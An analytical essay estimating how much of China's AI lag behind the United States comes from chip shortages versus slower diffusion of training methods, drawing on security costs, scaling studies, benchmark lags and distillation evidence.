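The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks secrets leak too fast for a large gap in methods to last. Its *Why America Wins* describes a world in which companies constantly learn from one another, within and across borders, by reading each other's papers, studying each other's models, and hiring and questioning each other's researchers. The group thinks this is why all the big companies in the United States and China are within about a year of one another. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, mainly because it has less compute.

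That scenario is about capability, and a developer with fewer chips would trail even if it learned every method immediately, so the implied lag in methods is at most three to six months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a very different view in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that within a few years, breakthroughs in methods would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that American companies would be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. He expected the gap to be much larger than before because the leading companies had stopped publishing and were making nearly all the important advances themselves.

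Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. At that rate, an advantage worth 10 times the compute takes two years to build up, and one worth 100 times takes four. With a tenfold compute ratio, the two views lead to very different splits:

| View | Diffusion lag | Method factor | Chip share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: secrets leak | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.8 | 80–89% |
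| *Situational Awareness*: secrets hold, worth 10 times the compute | 2 years | 10 | 50% |
| *Situational Awareness*: secrets hold, worth 100 times the compute | 4 years | 100 | 33% |

The two sides disagree less about the present than the table suggests. Aschenbrenner also thought that security at American companies was terrible and that, unless it improved, key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, that is, by the middle of 2026. The large numbers are estimates of what the companies could gain by keeping their secrets. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the companies can do this without giving up too much. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security but doubts that this will stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028.

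Events since 2024 support the AI Futures Project's view in the case of one important breakthrough. Aschenbrenner expected the next advance to come from reinforcement learning and related techniques, and warned that China would be stuck without it. Reasoning models were that advance, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had their own within about four months of OpenAI's o1. Leaks may have helped them, but better security would hardly have stopped them, because OpenAI revealed the most important fact by selling the product.

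But reasoning models are the kind of method that is hardest to protect through secrecy. Aschenbrenner's argument remains unsettled for methods that outsiders can't observe. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are weak evidence that such methods exist.

Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. This is some evidence against the most extreme view of leaks. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. If Chinese companies received and could use all of that, they would have little reason to repeat the experiments. The two companies may be testing their own ideas or adapting borrowed ones, so the finding doesn't rule out large leaks, but it suggests that Chinese companies aren't regularly receiving ready-made methods.

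### What more secrecy could achieve

Secrecy would lengthen the lag for some methods and do little for others. Suppose half of the leader's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from methods that outsiders can observe and half from hidden ones. If observable methods spread in four months and hidden ones in eight, the average lag is six months. With threefold annual progress and a tenfold compute ratio, chips account for 81% of the gap. If better security extends the lag for hidden methods to two years and leaves the lag for observable ones unchanged, the average rises to 14 months and the chip share falls to 64%. The leader's advantage in methods roughly doubles, from a factor of 1.7 to 3.6.

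The most promising way to achieve this is to let fewer people know each method. *Situational Awareness* estimates that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, while only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough. In the example with a 2% chance of leaving, cutting the number of people who know a method from 1,000 to 50 lengthens the average wait before one of them leaves from 18 days to a year. Aschenbrenner writes that staff at quantitative trading firms could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms manage to keep it, which suggests that this approach can work.

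Tighter security would slow researchers down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. The first two are mostly good practice and add little burden. At the third, staff begin to notice the restrictions, and the top two would change how a company works.

At the highest level, researchers could not work from home on protected methods, would face limits on travel, and might have to live on site. They could belong to only one of the most sensitive projects. A researcher who needed a result from another such project would not know whom to ask. An office would pass on the request, two people from the other project would prepare a summary with the secrets removed, a security officer would check it, and someone would deliver it in person. Such delays could seriously harm AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams.

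The restrictions would also have to cover AI systems. An assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one team's method to another, so keeping teams strictly separate would make the assistant less useful.

Very strict security rules could speed up the spread of methods. The AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if they had to work without phones on a military base. If only 50 people know a method but harsh conditions raise each person's chance of joining a Chinese developer from 2% to 6% a year, the average wait until one of them does so falls from a year to four months. Rules that made Chinese-born researchers feel unwelcome would be especially risky, because many of them now choose to stay in the United States.

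*Situational Awareness* argues that security is worthwhile even if it slows American research by 10%, because the country would keep an advantage that it would otherwise lose to theft. The formula supports this, at least for a competitor that only copies. When the leader slows down, the copier has less to copy, so the leader's advantage grows as long as the lag increases by a larger factor than research slows. With a 10% slowdown, the lag has to rise only from 6 months to 6.7. If security halved the speed of research, the lag would have to double to 12 months.

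Security precautions that slow the leader's research would not slow a competitor that makes its own discoveries, and the leading companies also compete with one another. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company whose research is 10% slower would improve its methods 19-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. An American rival that skipped the precautions would then have methods about 40% more efficient. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company is better off if only the others accept the slowdown. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular company.

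## What a borrowed method still needs before it works at scale

A developer that learns a rival's method, from a paper or a new employee, rarely gets the full gain straight away. It has to find settings that suit its own models, prepare the data, and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Getting more chips adds to this work, because a team that has a method working on 10,000 chips may never have tried it on 100,000.

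### Tuning, data and long runs

A borrowed method still needs tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text changes a model's weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested a training recipe dating from GPT-3 that many researchers still used as their baseline. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, a gain that few new methods match. A developer that copied the recipe exactly would have missed this gain.

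Good settings for one method can be bad for a similar one. AdamW, the standard optimizer, works best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights toward zero) of about 0.1, while a related optimizer, Lion, works best with about 0.6. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the default settings in popular training software can change which optimizer comes out ahead. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer, on batches of more than 128 sequences. SGD worked with smaller batches and settings from another team's paper, but anyone without that paper might have concluded that it was useless for Transformers. Even with those changes, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW.

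The best settings also change as the budget grows. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and fitted these rules for mixture-of-experts models:

learning rate = 1.16 × C^−0.153

batch size = 0.0694 × C^0.364

Here C is the number of operations in the training run. A developer that gets ten times the compute should make its batches 2.3 times as large and cut its learning rate by 30%. Retuning with rules like these takes fairly little compute, because a team can fit them on small runs. Tian and colleagues fitted theirs on runs of up to 10²⁰ operations and correctly predicted good settings for runs three times as large. Frontier runs are more than 100,000 times as large, and nobody outside the leading companies can say how well the rules hold at that scale.

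Methods also interfere with one another, as Zhipu AI found when Muon worked badly with DeepSeek's latent attention. Gundlach and colleagues tested four changes to the original Transformer design. Based on their separate effects, the changes should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but they cut it by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers had measured the separate effects by removing one part at a time from a modern recipe, which may have overstated each part's value because the rest of the recipe relied on it. For the same reason, a developer that borrows a method can gain less than expected if its recipe differs from the leader's.

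Borrowing data takes more work than borrowing an architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by pairing publicly known model recipes with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better data without copying the architecture used with it.

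Any Chinese developer could download the collections in this test, but the leading companies' data is private, and a competitor would have to build its own pipeline for collecting, cleaning and mixing text to match it. The twelvefold figure probably exaggerates how much that matters at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that small models have little room for useless text, while large ones can learn from nearly anything. They also tested the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, and models trained on quite different data might have done best on a programming test.

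Patel and Han think much of the research on models since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, calculations overflow, memory runs out and training becomes unstable. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small test, so a developer with few chips could easily skip it. The developer would then need the method as soon as it tried a much larger run.

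Hardware failures also become a bigger problem. Suppose each chip breaks down and stops the whole run once every five years on average, and each stop costs 15 minutes of work:

| Chips in the run | Average time between stops | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 5% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 36% |

Chip failures interrupt a training run more often as the number of chips grows. A team with 1,000 chips can restart its run by hand after a failure and lose little time. With 100,000 chips, it needs software that detects a broken chip, replaces it and resumes the run within a minute or two. The team can write much of this software in advance, but it can't fully test it without the chips.

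Engineers who have worked on very large training runs save time at this stage. When the loss suddenly jumps, they have some idea whether to wait, go back to a saved copy of the model or look for a faulty chip. A less experienced team may spend days finding out. A developer can hire some people with this experience, so lacking it is a reason to expect a delay after a chip delivery but not a permanent handicap. No published study measures how much time this experience saves.

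### When a method's gain grows with compute

Scale-dependent methods are worth more to a developer with more compute, even if everyone uses them equally well. Gundlach and colleagues describe this with a gain function, f(C). A model trained with the new method needs C ÷ f(C) operations to perform as well as one trained with the old method on C operations. If f(10²⁰) is 4, for example, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to match the old one at 10²⁰.

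The usual compute-equivalent gain is the value of f at one budget. It describes a method completely only if f is constant, and whether f is constant depends on how quickly the loss falls under each method. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−p with the old method and C^−q with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

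If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues measured p = 0.067 for the LSTM and q = 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With these values, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its own compute grows tenfold. That fits the earlier figures, where the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as compute grew nearly 30-fold from about 10¹⁵ operations.

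By contrast, the benefit of the Transformer's later improvements grows only slowly with compute. Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) raised training efficiency by 17%, and a better way to encode word order raised it by 44%, while different learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5%. A 2017-style Transformer had a q of 0.089, so the modern version's advantage grows by only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute.

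The other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale was a better way to divide compute between a model's size and its training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derived, the newer rule makes little difference at 10²⁰ operations, but it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 8 at 1.3 × 10²³.

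At 2023 compute budgets, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues measured 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

The experiments behind the 352-fold figure were tiny. The final runs took three days on eight old Nvidia chips, and the figure extends a line fitted below about 10¹⁷ operations to 1.3 × 10²², a factor of more than 100,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a similar extrapolation in the paper's first version heroic. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might have made the LSTM scale better, since few researchers have tried to train large ones. Epoch AI also objects that models improved a lot in a recent year when training compute hardly grew. Better data can explain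 that improvement, but scale-dependent methods can't.

Still, some methods probably give different gains at different scales, and Tian and colleagues found a similar effect in mixture-of-experts models, which developers use now. Trained on the same trillion tokens, a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, using less than a seventh of the compute. By the formula they fitted, the gain rises by about a quarter each time compute grows tenfold.

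This suggests, though none of these researchers tested it directly, that part of what looks like poor methods at a developer short of chips may simply be the effect of its smaller scale. If two developers use identical mixture-of-experts recipes but one has ten times the compute, the larger one gets about 26% more from each chip than the smaller one, measured against an ordinary Transformer. Assuming threefold progress a year, an outsider could mistake this for a lead in methods of two and a half months. That apparent lead would disappear if the smaller developer received ten times the chips, even if its methods stayed the same.

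The effect could be much larger for a new method whose scaling advantage matched the Transformer's over the LSTM. The difference between the two developers would then be 2.4-fold, which looks like ten months of progress. That difference would disappear only if the smaller developer already knew the method, so the argument doesn't reduce the disadvantage from methods that the leaders have kept secret.

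### Methods suited to scarce chips

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit to developers with a lot of compute. From published papers, it estimates gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. It estimates gains of only about 1.7-fold each for two compute-independent advances, rotary position embedding and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range.

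These estimates are rough. The 11 for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. But the team also ran its own experiments on two sizes of a small language model, with these results:

| Method | Classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
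| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient. Multi-query attention and sparse attention did a lot of harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one, as one would expect of compute-dependent methods. But neither actually helped, so the claim that they pay off at scale still rests on other people's work. (Multi-query attention is useful mainly because it makes finished models cheaper to run.)

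The results for the supposedly independent methods fit the classification less well. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped each run after 50,000 steps, long before training was complete. But if the gain kept falling at anything like this rate, a developer that chose its methods by testing small models would gain much less from them at large scale.

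Wen and colleagues found a similar decline for newer optimizers. Muon and others that work on whole matrices of weights were about 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have since used Muon for much larger models, so they evidently still find it worthwhile. They may have adopted it for its stability or improved it, and the trend may also have leveled off.

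Researchers' hardware can influence which method they think is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers* ranked MARS and AdEMAMix, two variants of AdamW, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon better than MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. *Benchmarking Optimizers* apparently used between one and eight H100 chips, which suits small batches, where MARS and AdEMAMix do well. Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about twelve H100s and needed larger batches to use them fully. If a hardware difference this small can change a ranking, a tenfold increase in a developer's chips could too.

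Data filtering is the clearest case of a method that can become harmful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low but the best when there was enough of it, provided that the models had at least 330 million parameters and read the sample many times. Larger models even learned something useful from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

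A Chinese developer with new chips would not have to stop filtering its training data, though. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat using a common filter at about 10³⁰ operations. The average top Chinese developer could do roughly 10²⁷ in three months if it used all its chips for one run, so even ten times as many chips would provide only a hundredth of the compute needed. Somewhat looser filters could help at much lower levels of compute. The developer would have to test this, and its old experiments would be a poor guide.

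A shortage of chips can also change what researchers look for. Barnett expects a team with little compute to run smaller experiments, give up sooner on ideas that show no early promise, and favor methods that suit small models. That would leave it with a weaker recipe for large ones. But some methods that appeal to developers short of chips are also among the best at scale, including mixture of experts and several techniques in DeepSeek-V3.

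### How much compute discovery takes

Barnett also estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the 36 methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the experiments in each method's original paper. Many needed surprisingly little. The original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no training, because they do the same calculation more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits the data needed for training among many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

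Barnett then estimated how many of the methods legal limits on compute would have blocked. Either a ban on using more operations than it took to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have blocked about half. Researchers would have worked around such limits to some extent, so the true effect would have been smaller. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

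Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, thinks the controls will slow progress because the most valuable methods are hard to discover and confirm without a lot of compute. This view can be reconciled with Barnett's, because Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and most later tests on large models. Josephson thinks those later tests take a lot of compute, which can be true even when inventing the method took little.

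The compute needed to invent methods is also rising. For methods that needed real training runs, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, developing the typical method would take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. An average top Chinese developer has the equivalent of about 330,000 H100s, which is easily enough for a few such projects but not for hundreds of them, or for tests at the scale of the largest American models.

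A developer short of chips gains most from borrowing scale-dependent methods, because it would probably reject them after a small test of its own. If it learns that the leader uses such a method, it can ignore the poor result and prepare to use the method once it has more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that these methods become easier to recognize as compute grows. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. A large chip delivery could therefore help a developer discover some of the leaders' secrets on its own.

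MiniMax and Zhipu AI, as mentioned earlier, spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Both published their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
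|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, failed runs, artificial training data and unreleased models. Zhipu AI spent about seven times as much on these as on final runs, not far from OpenAI's ratio of nine, so copying has not removed the need for experiments.

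MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs, as expected of a company that copies more. Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. But much of MiniMax's figure comes from its video model, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence on copying inconclusive because they have data on only three companies and had to assume how efficiently each used its chips.

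OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Zhipu AI on research outside final training runs. Borrowing methods may explain how Zhipu AI produces competitive models while spending so much less.

### Adding an absorption delay to the estimate

The simplest way to include this work in the estimate is to add an absorption delay, a, to the diffusion lag, τ. The lag ends when a restricted developer has a method working at its present scale, and the absorption delay is the further time the developer needs to get nearly the full benefit on a much larger cluster. The method factor just after a chip delivery is then g^(τ + a) instead of g^τ.

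With methods improving threefold a year, a lag of six months and a compute ratio of 10, the delay has this effect:

| Absorption delay | Method factor | Share of the gap due to chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1 month | 1.9 | 78% |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 74% |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 68% |

A delay of one to six months seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it. One month might be enough if the team only has to retune its settings and its software already works well with the extra chips. Six months would allow for one failed large run and one successful one, at about three months each, which is Epoch AI's rough figure for the length of a run. The delay should not include the first successful run at the old scale, because lags based on model release dates already count it.

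Some methods take longer to adapt than others. If half of the leader's recent progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from methods that work at any size, and the other half came from methods that take six months to adapt, the average delay is three months. The delay also shrinks with practice. Once a developer has trained two or three models on its new cluster, little of the delay should remain, though its lag in learning the leader's newest methods may not have changed. An estimate for the first months after a chip delivery should therefore use τ + a, while an estimate for two years later can use τ alone.

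Whether the delay counts as a chip problem or a methods problem depends partly on definitions. The developer lacks experience with large clusters because it had none, so the original cause is the chip shortage. But the developer will still lack that experience when new chips arrive, so in a forecast of what those chips will do immediately, the delay counts as a methods problem.

The estimate also needs a check on which methods change with scale. A developer could train models of at least three sizes with and without each important method, fit the two slopes and calculate f(C) for its new budget. The published results already allow a rough version:

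| Method | Compared with | Change in gain when compute grows tenfold | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Ordinary Transformer | × 1.26 | Tian and colleagues |
| Modern Transformer design | 2017-style Transformer | × 1.11 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Muon and similar optimizers | AdamW | × 0.88 | Wen and colleagues |

If these effects multiply, a developer with ten times the compute gets about 1.2 times as much from the same recipe. At threefold progress a year, that looks like a lead of about two months. If someone compares two such developers' models and concludes that the leader's methods are 1.7 times as efficient, the real advantage in methods is about 1.4 times (1.7 divided by 1.2). The follower could close the rest of the gap with more chips. The correction does not apply to a lag estimated from the dates of papers and model releases, because that estimate does not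 compare efficiency.

The table's largest omission is reinforcement learning, for which nobody has published a gain function. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, because training can only reinforce successes and a weak model rarely succeeds at hard tasks. If so, a restricted developer with a good reinforcement learning recipe would gain more from new chips than the table suggests.

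## Checking the split against observed capability

A tenfold compute advantage, threefold annual progress in methods and a six-month diffusion lag give the leader a total advantage of about 17-fold. RAND's rounded historical rates are a threefold yearly gain from methods and a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, so the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 17-fold gap takes between 12 and 13 months to build up, so Chinese models should trail by about that long. Most recent measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, so either one of the inputs is wrong or the measurements make those models look better than they are.

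### How many months behind

Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to about December 2025.

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 compares open models with closed ones, but the highest-scoring open models were Chinese, so it serves as a rough update. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, in the first months of the year. It also calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so eight points should take nearly seven months rather than four. The mismatch arises partly because the record moves in jumps. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it from about 150 to 153.5 in November 2025,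 a follower at 150.5 was as many months behind as one at 153.

The US government's estimate of the lag for 2026 is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI gave the models nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

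probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A fit to all the results then gives each model a score on a single scale, where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving it.

The gap depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 solved 97% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier.

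Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 started a much louder argument in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

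The most careful reply came from the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity or long texts. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which heavily weights agentic work and short coding tasks. On the Epoch index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which put K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

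K3 was weak in fields that are harder to master by practicing on popular tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3* points out that K3's unofficial Epoch score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a good model in line with earlier Chinese progress, and the claim that it closed the gap rests on a few favorable tests.

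The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So before this autumn, the lag was stable or shrinking slowly on most general measures.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has since scored 174 on the Epoch index, in November, which is above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5 had scored about 160 in June, so the record rose as much in five months as it used to in a year. American models passed K3's score in February or March, so if K3 were still China's best model, China would be nine to ten months behind in early December. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI each released a stronger model in November, which should make the true lag shorter. One of those models would need to score about 160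 for the lag to be less than six months.

### From months to efficiency

A capability lag can be turned into a gap in effective compute, and dividing that gap by the compute ratio leaves the part due to methods. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and the capability lag is L years, then

leader's method advantage = G^L ÷ R

With 15-fold annual growth, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 4.9-fold. If the leader has ten times the compute, its method advantage is 4.9 ÷ 10, or 0.49, so the restricted developer gets about twice as much out of each chip as the leader. But if the leader has only 3.5 times the compute, as Parrack estimated for a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, its method advantage is 1.4. With methods improving threefold a year, that is a diffusion lag of about 3.6 months.

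The answer therefore depends on the compute ratio, R. For a seven-month lag, the two developers are equally efficient if R is 4.9. The restricted developer appears more efficient than the leader if R is higher, and less efficient if it is lower. Published ratios for companies fall both above and below 4.9.

The length of the capability lag matters too:

| Capability lag | Basis | Gap in effective compute | Leader's method advantage if R = 10 | Leader's method advantage if R = 3.5 |
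|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | DeepSeek V4, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, open models in 2026 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 months | Kimi K3, preliminary Epoch score | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI, Chinese average since 2023 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4, CAISI | 6.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 14 months | Epoch AI, Chinese maximum since 2023 | 24 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

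If the capability gap is eight months, as CAISI estimates, and the compute ratio is 3.5, the method advantage is 1.7, which corresponds to a diffusion lag of six months. That agrees well with the dates of papers and model releases. With a compute ratio of 10, every lag in the table except the longest implies that Chinese developers have better methods than the American leaders. That is hard to believe, because as far as anyone can tell, the Chinese companies learned reasoning, the most important recent method, from an American product.

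The growth rate is less certain than the tidy 3 × 5 suggests. In some recent periods training compute grew slowly, and in 2026 progress may have sped up. Here is the seven-month lag again with three growth rates:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Gap | Leader's method advantage if R = 10 | Leader's method advantage if R = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (methods 3, compute 2) | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
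| 15-fold (methods 3, compute 5) | 4.9 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 50-fold (methods 10, compute 5) | 9.8 | 0.98 | 2.8 |

If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, it grows almost exactly tenfold in seven months, so the paradox at R = 10 goes away. Chips would explain the whole gap, and the diffusion lag would be zero. At R = 3.5, the implied diffusion lag is 5.4 months. With faster growth, the same capability lag corresponds to a larger gap in effective compute, which leaves more room for a disadvantage in methods.

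Epoch AI's compute estimates allow a more direct comparison within a few pairs of models. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a speculative figure, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much. Kimi came out three months later and scored five points lower. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 reasoning model and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nearly the same compute and came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. The Qwen3 model scored about five points higher.

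These pairs suggest that the best Chinese developers are at least not far behind in efficiency, but they are weak evidence. OpenAI had little reason to put its most valuable secrets into a model that anyone could download. American companies also differ in efficiency. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower, so almost any Chinese developer would look very efficient compared with xAI.

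### Distillation, tuned models and hidden ones

Distillation is probably the largest distortion. It makes a developer's own methods look better than they are. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but by less than tenfold.

The evidence for this guess is patchy. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, a method called distillation. This reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 84% of the mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% of the science questions, compared with R1's 72%. For a broader comparison, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training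 tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a developer that wants good reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

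Suppose distillation gave the restricted developer a threefold saving. At R = 10 and a seven-month lag, removing that saving would change the developer from twice as efficient as the leader to about 1.5 times less efficient, which corresponds to a diffusion lag of four months and a chip share of 86%. At R = 3.5, the same correction would raise the leader's method advantage from 1.4 to 4.2. The diffusion lag would then be almost 16 months, and chips would account for less than half of the gap. The correction makes the estimate plausible at R = 10 but implausible at R = 3.5, so anyone who thinks distillation matters a lot should also doubt that R is as low as 3.5.

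The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report comes from politicians who want tougher rules, and it doesn't specify how much of the progress it means. *On Kimi K3* describes distillation from Claude as clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nothing close to all of it. A two- or threefold saving would be consistent with both accounts.

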